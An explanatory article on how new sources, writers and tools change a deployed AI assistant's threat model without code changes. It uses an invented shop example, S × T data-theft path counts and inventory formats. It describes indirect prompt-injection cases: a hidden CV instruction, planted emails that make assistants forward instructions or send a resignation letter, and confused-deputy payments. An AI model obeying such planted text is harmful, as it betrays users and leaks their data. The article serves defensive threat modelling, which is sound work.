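# How new data sources, writers and tools change the threat model of a deployed AI system when its code does not change

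## How an AI assistant reads text and uses tools, and what a threat model records

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. Companies turn these models into assistants by adding ordinary software around them. Some of it fetches text for the model from documents, databases or the web. The rest gives the model tools, which are functions it can call to read data, such as looking up an order, or to act, such as sending a message. A source is any store or feed whose text can reach the model. A writer is any person or program that can put text into a source, whether or not they have an account with the operator, the company that runs the assistant.

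A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, who could attack it, by which routes, and what stops them. Text that an AI assistant reads from a source can redirect its model, so anyone who can write to that source belongs on the list of possible attackers. An administrator can add writers by changing a sharing permission, without any change to the code.

### One request, step by step

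In an invented example, an online shop's support staff use an AI assistant. The assistant has two sources: a handbook on returns, deliveries and refunds, which six employees write, and an order database, which holds customers' names, addresses and purchases. Support staff may open any customer's order, so the assistant may fetch any order for them. It receives only checked fields from the database, not the free-text notes that customers add at the checkout. Its only tool drafts replies, and a member of staff checks each draft before sending it.

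A customer calls to ask whether she can return a kettle she has already opened. The employee who answers types the question into the assistant in his own words, along with her order number.

The application (the ordinary software around the model) searches the handbook for the passages closest to the question and fetches the order. Finding passages in a document store and adding them to the model's input before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search ranks passages by relevance and ignores who wrote them unless the operator builds that in. Retrieval is also the time to apply permissions. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise operators to limit the search to what the user may see and to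 filter the results before the model receives them. Instructing the model to withhold certain records is a poor substitute, because a user may get it to ignore the instruction.

Next the application joins everything into one long text: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the drafting tool, the handbook passages, the order and the employee's question. This is the context, all the text the model has when it produces an answer or chooses an action. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes what feels like a conversation as a single growing document, to which the user adds some text and the model adds whatever continues it best.

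The model only generates text, and the application runs any tools. The model's text may be an answer for the employee, or it may name a tool and supply the inputs in an agreed format, in this case the drafting tool and the wording of a reply. The application recognises the format and runs the tool, which saves the reply and returns a short confirmation. The application adds the confirmation to the context, and the model continues from there. An assistant with more tools may repeat this loop dozens of times on one request, and each result can influence the next call.

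The shop's tool returns only a confirmation, but other tools return text that somebody else wrote, which makes their results a source like any other. If a user asks for the latest entry in an issue tracker (a shared list of faults and requests), the application fetches the entry and puts its full text into the context, whoever wrote it.

Operators don't have to write these links themselves. A connector is a packaged link to an outside service that gives the model sources, tools or both. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing a server's tools to an AI application. An MCP server may run a small local script that returns fixed information, or it may connect to a whole cloud service such as the code-hosting site GitHub. The tool descriptions also go into the model's context, so the supplier of a connector is also a writer. *Careful adoption of agentic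 AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that tools can send "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to the model and that misleading descriptions can skew its choice of tool. The shop starts with no connectors.

### Why text from any source can act as an instruction

The shop's developers supply the handbook passages as information and the system prompt as instructions, but the model has no such division. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and that nothing inherent in that text separates data from instructions. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a system that scores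 CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The model may do so. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a source and the model that reads the source follows them. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond being able to apply for a job.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of the attack. It showed that once an application retrieves text, an attacker can remotely attack other people's sessions, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing hostile prompts into a chatbot. The attacker can publish the planted text where a search will find it, email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or trick a user into pasting it in. The shop is exposed to the pasting route even in its starting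 state. If the employee had copied a customer's email into the assistant instead of putting her question in his own words, her text would have entered the context without anyone changing a setting.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) describes tests of whether an attacker can control an AI assistant by planting instructions in text it reads. Most of the demonstrations used a mock assistant built on GPT-4, with prepared content and tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, reading an address book and keeping notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email led the assistant to forward the planted instructions to people in the address book, whose own assistants could then read them. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to consult the notes, and then it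 followed the attacker's instructions again. The paper also reports a test of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, with instructions placed in an invisible part of a web page open in the browser. Bing Chat followed them, including some that its filter stopped when a user typed them into the chat.

These demonstrations, on models from early 2023, show that the route exists but do not measure how often it succeeds. The same team's attack on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was much less effective inside larger programs. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the weakness has persisted, and comparing it with an older weakness helps explain why.

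SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field on a web page, the application pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which supply the user's input separately from the command so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for suspicious text, and he expects such measures to make successful attacks less likely. But they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally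 mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

David C argues from how the models work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) draws on practice to reach a similar conclusion, that some planted instructions will get through and the design of the system has to allow for them. Atlas is a web browser with an assistant that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a second model, by rewarding its successes, to invent injections against the assistant and try them in simulation. One attack it found used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained the assistant against the attacks it had found and released the improved version, but it still expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever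 be fully 'solved'". It is more hopeful than David C about how far steady work can reduce the risk, though its post gives no success rates from before and after the update.

### What a threat model records

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, under *What is threat modeling?*, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Most modern practice uses four questions to organise the work. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) sets out their history and wording. Adam Shostack, a consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined the questions between 2006 and 2014, and he has a reason for each phrase.

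The answer to "What are we working on?" is a description of the system, often a diagram. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" leads a team to analyse everything that already exists, rather than the part it is working on and can easily change. This wording suits a team writing software, but it fits a finished assistant less well, since nobody is "working on" the assistant when an administrator lets more people edit the handbook. For such a system, the description has to cover settings and permissions as well as code.

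The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain, so that people can answer it without first agreeing on what counts as a threat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists attacker types that can help answer this question for assistants. They include the "external-content adversary", who controls something the system may later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket, and the insider with privileged access. The shop has no source that an external-content adversary could write to, so its answer begins with its own employees.

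A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing the risk, removing it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram and had found some threats. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the problems were fixed and whether the effort was worth it.

The description of the system should also mark its trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and where something should check them. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for developers on the Stellar payment network, recommends a data-flow diagram that shows where one system or process makes assumptions about trusting another. In the shop, one boundary runs around the handbook, where an editing permission separates the six employees from everyone else.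 Another lies between the saved draft and the customer, because the draft has to go through a member of staff. There is no trust boundary inside the context, so a diagram with a line between the system prompt and the handbook passages would show a protection that does not exist. The checks have to be where text enters the context and where the model's output leaves it.

What an attacker gains by crossing a boundary depends on what the program on the other side is allowed to do. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with few privileges tricks it into using its greater privileges for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate this with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises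 a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent was authorised to do these things.

A developer can fix a confused deputy in a conventional program, for example by making it check on whose behalf each request comes. A language model cannot reliably make that check, because text from every party appears in the same context. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises operators to plan as though the attacker had direct access to the tools. This assumption is harsh, but it sets an upper limit on the harm. The limit is a fraudulent payment for the purchasing agent and, for the shop, a bad draft that does no harm to a customer until a staff member sends it.

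The shop's first threat model is short enough to fit in a table.

| Question | Entry in the starting state |
|---|---|
| What are we working on? | An assistant for support staff. It reads a handbook with six writers, all employees, and checked fields from an order database that holds private customer data. Its one tool drafts replies and cannot send them. |
| What can go wrong? | One of the six, or someone using a stolen account of theirs, plants an instruction in the handbook. The model drafts a reply with false advice, or with another customer's details in it. |
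| What are we going to do about it? | Keep editing rights with the six. Have staff read every draft before sending it. Accept the risk that a tired reader misses something. |
| Did we do a good job? | Compare these entries with the live settings, and find out whether staff do catch a bad draft. |

The second row describes an attack path, a route from a writer through a source and the model to a tool and a harm. Every path in the shop's account starts with one of six known people, and none includes a tool that can send data out on its own. Private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out are most dangerous together. A permission in the handbook software limits the writers to these six people. The assistant's code does not set that permission and would run the same way with six hundred writers.

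## How the set of possible attackers changes while the code stays the same

Like the handbook's editing permission, other parts of an attack path lie outside the assistant's code. A connector setting determines which other sources the assistant reads, and the connector's supplier chooses which tools the connector offers. Permissions in the order database determine whose addresses and purchases the assistant can fetch. If the shop reviews its threat model only when developers change the code, it can miss a change to any of these.

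*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists the usual preconditions for each type of attack, and many of them are settings of this kind. An attacker needs permission to change a document store's contents in order to poison it, and can misuse a tool only if it is present. Attacks through cloud services typically rely on access tokens that allow more than the job requires. The survey's "malicious content provider", like Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's external-content adversary, controls text that the agent may read. Anyone who controls a page or document becomes a possible attacker when somebody connects it to the assistant, even if they do nothing and don't know about it.

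### Four kinds of change

Four kinds of change matter, and they differ mainly in who makes them and therefore in who can notice them.

| Kind of change | Example in the shop | Who makes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source | The assistant can search the support mailbox | Whoever manages the assistant's settings | Everyone who can email the shop can put text into the context |
| New writers | Contractors can edit the handbook | Whoever manages the handbook | More people can write to a source the model already reads |
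| New tool | The assistant can fetch web pages | Whoever manages the assistant's settings | Text in the context can lead to an action that was impossible before |
| Supplier change | The mailbox connector gains a function for sending email | The connector's supplier | Any of the effects above, with no decision by the shop |

A single change can belong to more than one kind. The supplier's new sending function is also a new tool, and it needs a separate entry because nobody at the shop chose to add it. This can happen because a server that uses the Model Context Protocol advertises its tools while the system is running, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) explains. The shop's code sends the same request for the server's list of tools even when the list gets longer.

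Adding new writers leaves even less trace, because the assistant keeps the same sources and tools, and the manager who shares the handbook with contractors may not know that an assistant reads it. A supplier can also replace the model itself, which leaves every route unchanged but may affect how readily the model follows a planted instruction.

### Counting the paths to customer data

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies an older method, source-sink analysis, to AI agents. An attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In a data theft, the sink is an outward tool, which can pass data to someone outside the organisation through a message, web request or shared record. The source is outsider-written, meaning that it has at least one writer the operator does not employ or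 control.

This gives a simple count. Let S be the number of outsider-written sources and T the number of outward tools. Because all the text shares one context, each source can pair with each tool:

data-theft paths = S × T

The formula applies only if the assistant can reach private data, since otherwise an attacker has nothing to steal. Throughout the example, the shop's assistant can fetch any customer's order, and its developers change no code.

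| State of the shop's assistant | S | T | Data-theft paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shop indexes the support mailbox | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The mailbox supplier adds sending | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The shop adds web fetching | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The shop opens the handbook to contractors | 3 | 2 | 6 |

At the start, only employees write the handbook, and the drafting tool does not count as an outward channel because a staff member checks each draft before it leaves. The shop then connects its support mailbox so that the assistant can look up earlier correspondence. This greatly widens the set of possible attackers, because anyone who knows the support address can now put text into the assistant's context. But the assistant still cannot send anything out without a staff check, so a reviewer concerned only with data theft would have good reason to approve the connection.

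Some weeks later the supplier of the mailbox connector adds a function for sending email, and the application makes it available to the model. A stranger's email could now lead the model to fetch a customer's order and send the details to an outside address. Staff still check every draft, but the new function sends messages without their review.

Web fetching is both a source and an outward tool. Anyone may have written the page it reads, and each request sends an address, which can contain data, to somebody else's server. The mailbox and the web can now each be paired with email or web requests, so there are four paths instead of one. In general, adding a function that is both a source and an outward tool to a system with S sources and T outward tools raises the number of paths from S × T to (S + 1) × (T + 1), an increase of S + T + 1.

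Finally, the shop lets contractors from another company edit the handbook. The assistant has read the handbook since its first day, so its settings don't change. But the handbook is now a source that outsiders can write to, which adds one path for each of the two outward tools.

Neither of the changes behind the first path would have created a path alone. Indexing the mailbox without a sending function gives 1 × 0 = 0 paths, and adding the function without an outsider-written source gives 0 × 1 = 0. A reviewer who compares each change with the original approved system will pass both. To catch the path, the reviewer has to compare the second change with the current system, including the changes that earlier reviews approved.

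Spera (2026) proves a general version of this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. An ordinary arrow in a diagram of capabilities leads from one capability to another, so it cannot show that an outcome needs several capabilities at once. Spera uses arrows with several starting points, which take effect only when all of them are present. In the shop, one such arrow would start at three capabilities (reading private orders, reading outsiders' text and sending email) and lead to the theft of customer data. Two components that cannot reach a forbidden outcome alone may reach it together, so checking each one separately does not guarantee that the combined system is safe.

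Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In the paper's test of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that depended on several capabilities jointly. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is evidence that such steps are common in agents' work, but it doesn't measure how many are dangerous. Spera also has a commercial interest, because a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

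The same reasoning applies to skills, which are packaged abilities that an agent can load. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) derives a one-way rule that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe, but safe skills may form an unsafe combination. Someone who vets each skill separately never examines the combinations. S × T is one-way in the same sense, because removing a source or an outward tool can never add a path.

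Permission checks on individual tools don't close this gap. *ChainCaps* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, passing each tool's permission check. Without the paper's proposed defence, such attacks succeeded between 25% and 68% of the time in tests of five leading models on 82 tasks.

### What the count leaves out

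S × T counts every path equally. A stranger risks nothing by emailing the shop under a false name, while a contractor who plants an instruction in the handbook risks losing a contract. The count also doesn't change with the number of people who can write to a source, so fifty contractors add no more paths than one, even though they give an attacker more accounts to steal. To estimate risk, a reviewer would have to weight each path by the likelihood of an attack and the harm it could do, but those figures are seldom available.

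A path for an attack doesn't mean the attack will succeed, so a reviewer who finds one has reason to check the defenses along it. OpenAI reports that most of the data-theft attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. When an attack does persuade the model, a separate check may catch the transmission and either block it or ask the user to confirm. But OpenAI doesn't give a percentage for the attempts that fail, and the same post describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request.

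A count of zero can also be misleading, because some attacks need no outward tool. Another page from OpenAI describes a user who asks an assistant to research apartments. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one listing, and the assistant recommends that apartment even though others fit the user's needs better. The shop is exposed to this kind of harm as soon as it indexes the mailbox, while S × T is still zero. A planted email could lead the assistant to misstate the refund rules, and an employee could repeat the mistake to a customer. A tool that only changes internal records can also do damage, as can an employee who writes to the handbook in bad faith. The shop therefore has to include these harms separately in its threat model.

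### How the count relates to the attack-surface metric

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines the attack surface as the part of a system's resources that an attacker can use against it. It divides these resources into three groups. Methods are the functions through which data enters or leaves the system. Channels are the connections an attacker can use to reach it, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files, that the system shares with a possible attacker.

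They define all three relative to an environment, which includes the attacker, the shared data and the other systems nearby. The handbook therefore becomes an untrusted data item once a possible attacker can write to it, even though the assistant's code has not changed. Practical measurement depends more on code. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) compared two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. They identified the methods that receive or send data by searching the source code for calls to particular library functions. Such a search would return the same list for the shop before and after the contractors arrived.

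The 2007 report also warns that simply counting resources is "misleading", because they do not contribute equally. The metric therefore gives each resource a weight, the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of gaining the access rights to use it. The result consists of three separate totals:

⟨sum over methods, sum over channels, sum over untrusted data items⟩

Manadhata and Wing assume that every resource has an exploitable flaw, since nobody can predict which flaws attackers will find. S × T is similarly cautious, because it counts a path even if the model would usually refuse. Manadhata and Wing also concede that adding up weights can give odd results. A system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 scores worse than one with a single entry point of weight 999, although the first seems more secure. They recommend comparing only similar systems, such as two versions of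 the same program. Comparing the shop's assistant with its own earlier state fits that advice reasonably well, until the assistant gains a far more powerful tool, such as one that makes payments.

The sums and the product differ in the second row of the shop's table, when the shop indexes the mailbox. The metric rises because there is a new way in, but S × T stays at zero because a theft also needs a way out. The metric's rise is a useful warning about false answers, which S × T does not measure. With fixed weights, however, the mailbox adds the same amount to the totals whether or not the assistant can send email, so the totals do not show when theft becomes possible.

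In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni and colleagues make a much stronger claim about growth. They write that when an agent gains tools, memory, credentials, a file system and links to other agents, its attack surface "grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum". They observe that a file reader and an email sender are each harmless alone but together allow data theft, the same interaction as in the shop. However, they offer no measurements to support the general claim, and it cannot be literally true of every addition. The product of all five would be zero for an agent without memory, yet a stranger could still attack that agent by email. S × T supports only the narrower claim that the number of paths equals the number of outsider-written sources times the number of outward tools. If one number stays fixed, paths grow in proportion to the other.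 For example, ten such sources and one outward tool make ten paths.

A sum can also allow for interaction if its weights can change. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an agent system, gives each exposed interface a weight and adds up the weights. Each weight is the product of four factors: the probability of a successful attack, the importance of what the attack reaches, the privilege the attacker gains and how long the weakness stays open. Under this formula, exposure can grow faster than the number of capabilities an operator adds, for instance when one addition unlocks several attack paths that depend on it. In the shop, the sending function would add its own weight and also raise the mailbox's weight.

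Neither approach includes much detail about the attackers. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021) cites an earlier literature review that sorted definitions of the attack surface into six groups: methods, adversaries, flows, features, barriers and reachable vulnerabilities. Manadhata and Wing represent all adversaries as one user and leave out their skill and resources. S × T follows flows from a source to a tool but represents the writers only with a yes-or-no value. An operator therefore has to identify the writers separately.

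A lower score doesn't guarantee improvement, either. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software can shrink the attack surface without making the system safer. If the shop removed a scanner that checks incoming mail for malicious content, it would have one fewer function taking in outside text, but also less protection against that text.

### How a threat model goes stale

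The shop's first threat model contains statements that were true when the team wrote them, such as "only six employees can edit the handbook" and "the assistant cannot send anything itself". A threat model is outdated once a statement like this becomes false and nobody corrects it.

Developers usually look for changes by comparing two versions of the code line by line. By the end of the shop's example, both statements would be false, but that comparison would show no differences because the lists of editors and tools were never in the code. Manadhata and Wing similarly note that a software specification's assumptions can change over time, so that "something that was not an error can become an error later".

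A threat model can become outdated even while its protections keep working. The code still sends every draft to the shop's staff, and they still read every one. A test of that step would pass, but it would not cover email that the assistant sends through the supplier's new function.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches an agent's source code for loops that could keep calling the model or its tools without an effective limit. An attacker could trigger such a loop with a crafted document and run up the operator's costs. They scanned 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of the program's 74 findings.

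Hou and colleagues' threat model lets attackers write documents, tickets and web addresses, but explicitly assumes that the agent's code, configuration and tool definitions are "fixed before deployment". A program that analyses code without running it needs something fixed to analyse. The assumption would fail if an operator's connector loaded tool definitions at runtime and the supplier changed one. The changed tool might complete a loop that was absent at the time of the scan. If its definition exists only on the supplier's server, scanning the operator's code again would give the same result.

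Christian Frichot writes in a newsletter for threatcl, a threat-modelling project, that "threat models change more slowly than code". He is discussing software that AI agents help to write, where code may arrive faster than people can review it. In his example, data flows into a payments service in much the same way whether a person or an agent writes the next change. He is probably right about that kind of work, because most code changes fix a fault or add a feature without giving anyone new a way into the system. A team that rebuilt its threat model after each change would waste most of the effort.

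In the shop's example, by contrast, the threat model changed four times while the code stayed the same. How often suppliers make such changes would have to be measured, but even if they are rare, watching the code will not reveal them. Frichot's own post gives a reason to expect this, because it counts retrieved documents and tool definitions as part of the security boundary, and both can change outside the operator's code.

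His argument holds better for what a threat model is meant to protect than for its list of writers and tools. He calls a good threat model "design intent made legible", meaning that it states what the system should do and which boundaries it must respect. The shop has always intended that a member of staff should check whatever the assistant sends to a customer. That intention can stay the same for years, and the shop can compare it with the live list of tools, which now includes the supplier's sending function.

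## Recording every source, writer and tool

To compare its threat model with the live system, the shop needs a register, which is a current list of what the assistant reads, who can write to those sources and what the assistant can do. The register has one entry for each source and one for each tool. Tools are fairly easy to list, but writers take longer to find because a permission page often shows only some of them.

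### What each entry contains

A source's entry lists its owner, the person who can change its permissions. It also lists who can write to the source and how they get that right, for example by name, through a group or by knowing an email address. How they get the right determines how the set of writers can grow. Only the owner can add someone to a list of six named editors, but a group's manager can add writers without the source's owner knowing.

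The entry also records how text reaches the index (the searchable copy from which the application retrieves passages) and how often the index refreshes. If the handbook's index refreshes every night, the application can keep retrieving a planted sentence for hours after an editor deletes it from the handbook. A sensitivity field describes the harm that would result if an outsider read the source. The last field is the date someone compared the entry with the live settings.

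A tool's entry gives its supplier, version, permissions and effects, whether it is outward, and whose credentials it uses. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the version number is weak evidence that the tool is unchanged, because the supplier can change it without changing the number. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an entry for a Model Context Protocol server that includes a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. An operator who doesn't have the supplier's files can instead store a hash of the tool's definition, and a program can later check the live definition against it.

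A tool's effects need their own field because tools increasingly do more than read. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

A tool labelled "read-only" can still be outward. *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes a sample inventory that lists a web search tool as read-only. The label is accurate in that a search changes nothing, but each search sends a query to an outside company, and the query can contain private data. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) suggests recording whether each tool acts as a source or a sink, along with its riskiest inputs, which is much closer to what the S × T count needs.

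The credentials field records the access that limits how much harm a tool can do. *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes documentation warning that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". The same connector can therefore reach more on a manager's laptop than on a new employee's, so the entry should name the account as well as the permissions the tool asks for.

### Finding the writers

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection in RAG*, an exercise for developers on a personal blog, describes a team that trusts every passage in its knowledge base because the knowledge base belongs to the company. Every night, though, it takes in new content, including partners' product documents, vendors' web pages and support threads in which customers have pasted their own text. According to the exercise, calling all this "our data" describes "where the bytes are stored, not who wrote them".

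tianpan.co's *Your RAG Corpus Trust Boundary Is Whoever Can Write to Its Sources* makes the same point by separating two groups of people. One group can change the software that collects and indexes text, and the other can write the text it collects. On an architecture diagram, a box for public reviews looks just like a box for internal documents, although anyone on the internet may be able to write the reviews. Both posts rely on invented cases, but an operator can check the distinction against its own stores.

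The first place to look for a source's writers is its permission page. The handbook's page originally listed six employees. The list of writers should also include administrators who can give themselves editing rights and, if the index includes comments, people who can only comment.

A permission page may list a group instead of people. Whoever is doing the search has to open the group, and any groups inside it, until only people and programs remain, and record who can add members. When the shop opened the handbook to contractors, the handbook's permission page gained one line, the name of a group. The group has nine members, and a manager at the contractors' company can add more without asking the shop. Guests, who have accounts with another organisation, may appear in the same list as employees. A sharing link that lets anyone edit adds writers who have no account.

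Public forms call for a search in the other direction, from the form to wherever its answers end up. One way is to type an unusual but harmless word into each form and then look for it in every source. For example, the shop's order-tracking page has a delivery-note box where a customer can ask the courier to leave a parcel with a neighbour. A word typed there appears in a field of the order database that the assistant receives.

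The developers had kept the free-text checkout notes away from the assistant, but they had classed the delivery note as a checked field because the software checks its length. A length check doesn't stop a customer from writing an instruction in the note. The note enters the context when an employee looks up the order, and the customer can cause that by calling with a question. Customers also type their own names, but the shop accepts only short names made up of letters, which leaves much less room for an instruction.

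The people who can send to a mailbox matter more than the people who can open it. The text they send may include subject lines, attachments and quoted messages from other people. If a calendar adds invitations automatically, an outsider can also put a title and description into it before the employee accepts.

Writers are especially hard to find when data is copied from one store to another. Suppose a company copies a supplier's product sheets into an internal folder every night. The folder's permission page may list only the synchronisation program's account as a writer, even though the supplier's employees write all the content. Whoever compiles the record therefore also has to check who can edit the original sheets, including groups and guests.

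Other programs import text from web pages, transcribe phone calls or turn emails into tickets. A reviewer therefore needs to find out where each program on a permission page gets its text. The access list for the shop's order database names two writers, the web-shop program and the warehouse system. A reviewer who stopped at that list would record no outside writers, but some of the web-shop program's text comes from the delivery note, which an outsider writes. The assistant is also a writer if it can save text to a source it later reads, as in Greshake and colleagues' demonstration with the planted notes.

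After the search, the entry should name the least trusted people who can write to the source. tianpan.co recommends designing defences for the worst writer in each population, since an average writer is no threat. The entry for the order database should therefore read "anyone who places an order" instead of "two programs".

### The shop's register

After all four changes, the shop's sources look like this.

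| Field | Handbook | Order database | Support mailbox | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of support | Web-shop manager | Head of support | None |
| Writers | Six employees and nine contractors | Anyone who places an order; warehouse staff | Anyone who knows the address | Anyone who can publish on the web |
| How they get the right | Employees by name, contractors through a group their company manages | Customers by ordering, staff through a warehouse account | By sending an email | By publishing a page |
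| How text reaches the model | Search index | Lookup by order number | Search index | Web-fetching tool |
| Refresh interval | Every night | At each request | Every 15 minutes | At each request |
| Sensitivity | Low | High: names, addresses, purchases | High: customers' letters | Public |
| Last checked | 1 October 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 2 October 2026 |

The tools need a shorter table.

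| Field | Save a draft | Send email | Fetch a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The shop | The mailbox connector's supplier | The shop |
| Version | 1.4 | No number; hash of the definition stored | 1.0 |
| Permissions | Create drafts | Send as the support address | Request any public page |
| Effects | Leaves a draft for staff to check | Delivers a message to any address | Sends a web address to an outside server and returns the page |
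| Outward | No, as long as staff check each draft | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials | The employee's account | The shared support account | None |

The mailbox connector's supplier is also a writer, because it writes the description of the sending tool. The shop records this under the tool and leaves it out of S, because the shop controls the description by approving the tool's definition.

The delivery note changes the count of data-theft paths at every stage after the first outward tool.

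| State of the assistant | S as first recorded | Corrected S | T | Paths as first recorded | Corrected paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shop indexes the mailbox | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The supplier adds sending | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The shop adds web fetching | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The shop opens the handbook to contractors | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The final count is 4 × 2 = 8 paths. The starting count is still zero, but the shop's first threat model wrongly listed only the six employees, or someone using their accounts, as possible attackers. A customer could already have used a delivery note to put a false refund rule into a draft.

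The correction also changes the assessment of the supplier's update. The sending function would have created a path through the delivery note even if the shop had not indexed the mailbox (1 × 1 = 1). According to the original entries, the function created a path only because the mailbox was already indexed. A reviewer working from those entries would have missed the path through the delivery note, however carefully they examined the function.

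### By hand, by export or as a bill of materials

A spreadsheet kept by hand can hold every field and can list writers who have no account. It suits a shop with four sources, but it becomes slow to check with hundreds, and it's accurate only as of the date it was last checked.

The spreadsheet can be checked against the lists of accounts, groups and permissions that administration consoles export, but these lists can omit people who supply text. An export from the shop's database would list the web-shop program but not the customers who use it. An export from the mailbox would list the employees who can open it but not the people who send mail to it. Field names can also mislead. In Amazon Web Services' registry of AI agents, the *Provenance* field records the type of service in which the registry detected an entry and doesn't identify who wrote the text.

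A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a system's parts. The software bill of materials (SBOM) began as a list of components and their suppliers, and several groups are now extending it to AI. CycloneDX, a widely used format, started at OWASP and is now an Ecma International standard. Its current version, 1.7, can describe outside services, which way data flows and where it crosses a trust boundary. CycloneDX's overview of the format mentions no field for the people who can write to a source, although an operator could add one as an extension. The format's "citations" identify who contributed information to the inventory.

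Version 2.0 of CycloneDX would put much more of the threat model in the register. CycloneDX expects to release it in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval in December. It will describe trust boundaries, data flows and a design's assumptions. For an agent, it will also list the tools the agent may call and where a person has to approve an action. The announcement doesn't mention recording who can write to each data source.

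Governments have approached the problem from the supply chain. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published voluntary minimum contents for an AI system's SBOM. These include data flows to outside services, such as looking up web pages. They also include each dataset's origin and creator, but only for datasets used during the life of the model, for instance in training or evaluation. Someone could therefore complete every element for the shop's assistant without discovering that contractors edit its handbook.

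The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) points out that OWASP has several separate projects with similar names. One generates inventories for models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). These inventories therefore describe the model but not what a company connects to it.

The Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM) is more relevant here. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, a working draft, covers an agent's tools, memory, connected servers and "knowledge", which roughly means its sources. Each knowledge entry has a name, a description, a schema and search settings. The draft is meant to show who authored each component, but that author may have written none of the component's text. It calls for an update when a knowledge source appears, disappears or changes its capabilities, so opening the handbook to contractors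 would not trigger one. The fields may still change, because current work on the Agent Control Standard, an agent-control framework that joined OWASP in 2026, includes extending AgBOM.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) comes closest to recording writers. Its format gives each retrieval source a trust label and also covers tool permissions, side effects, credentials and human approval. Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format and made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding tools, widening permissions and removing approval steps. Their program identified all 33 changes.

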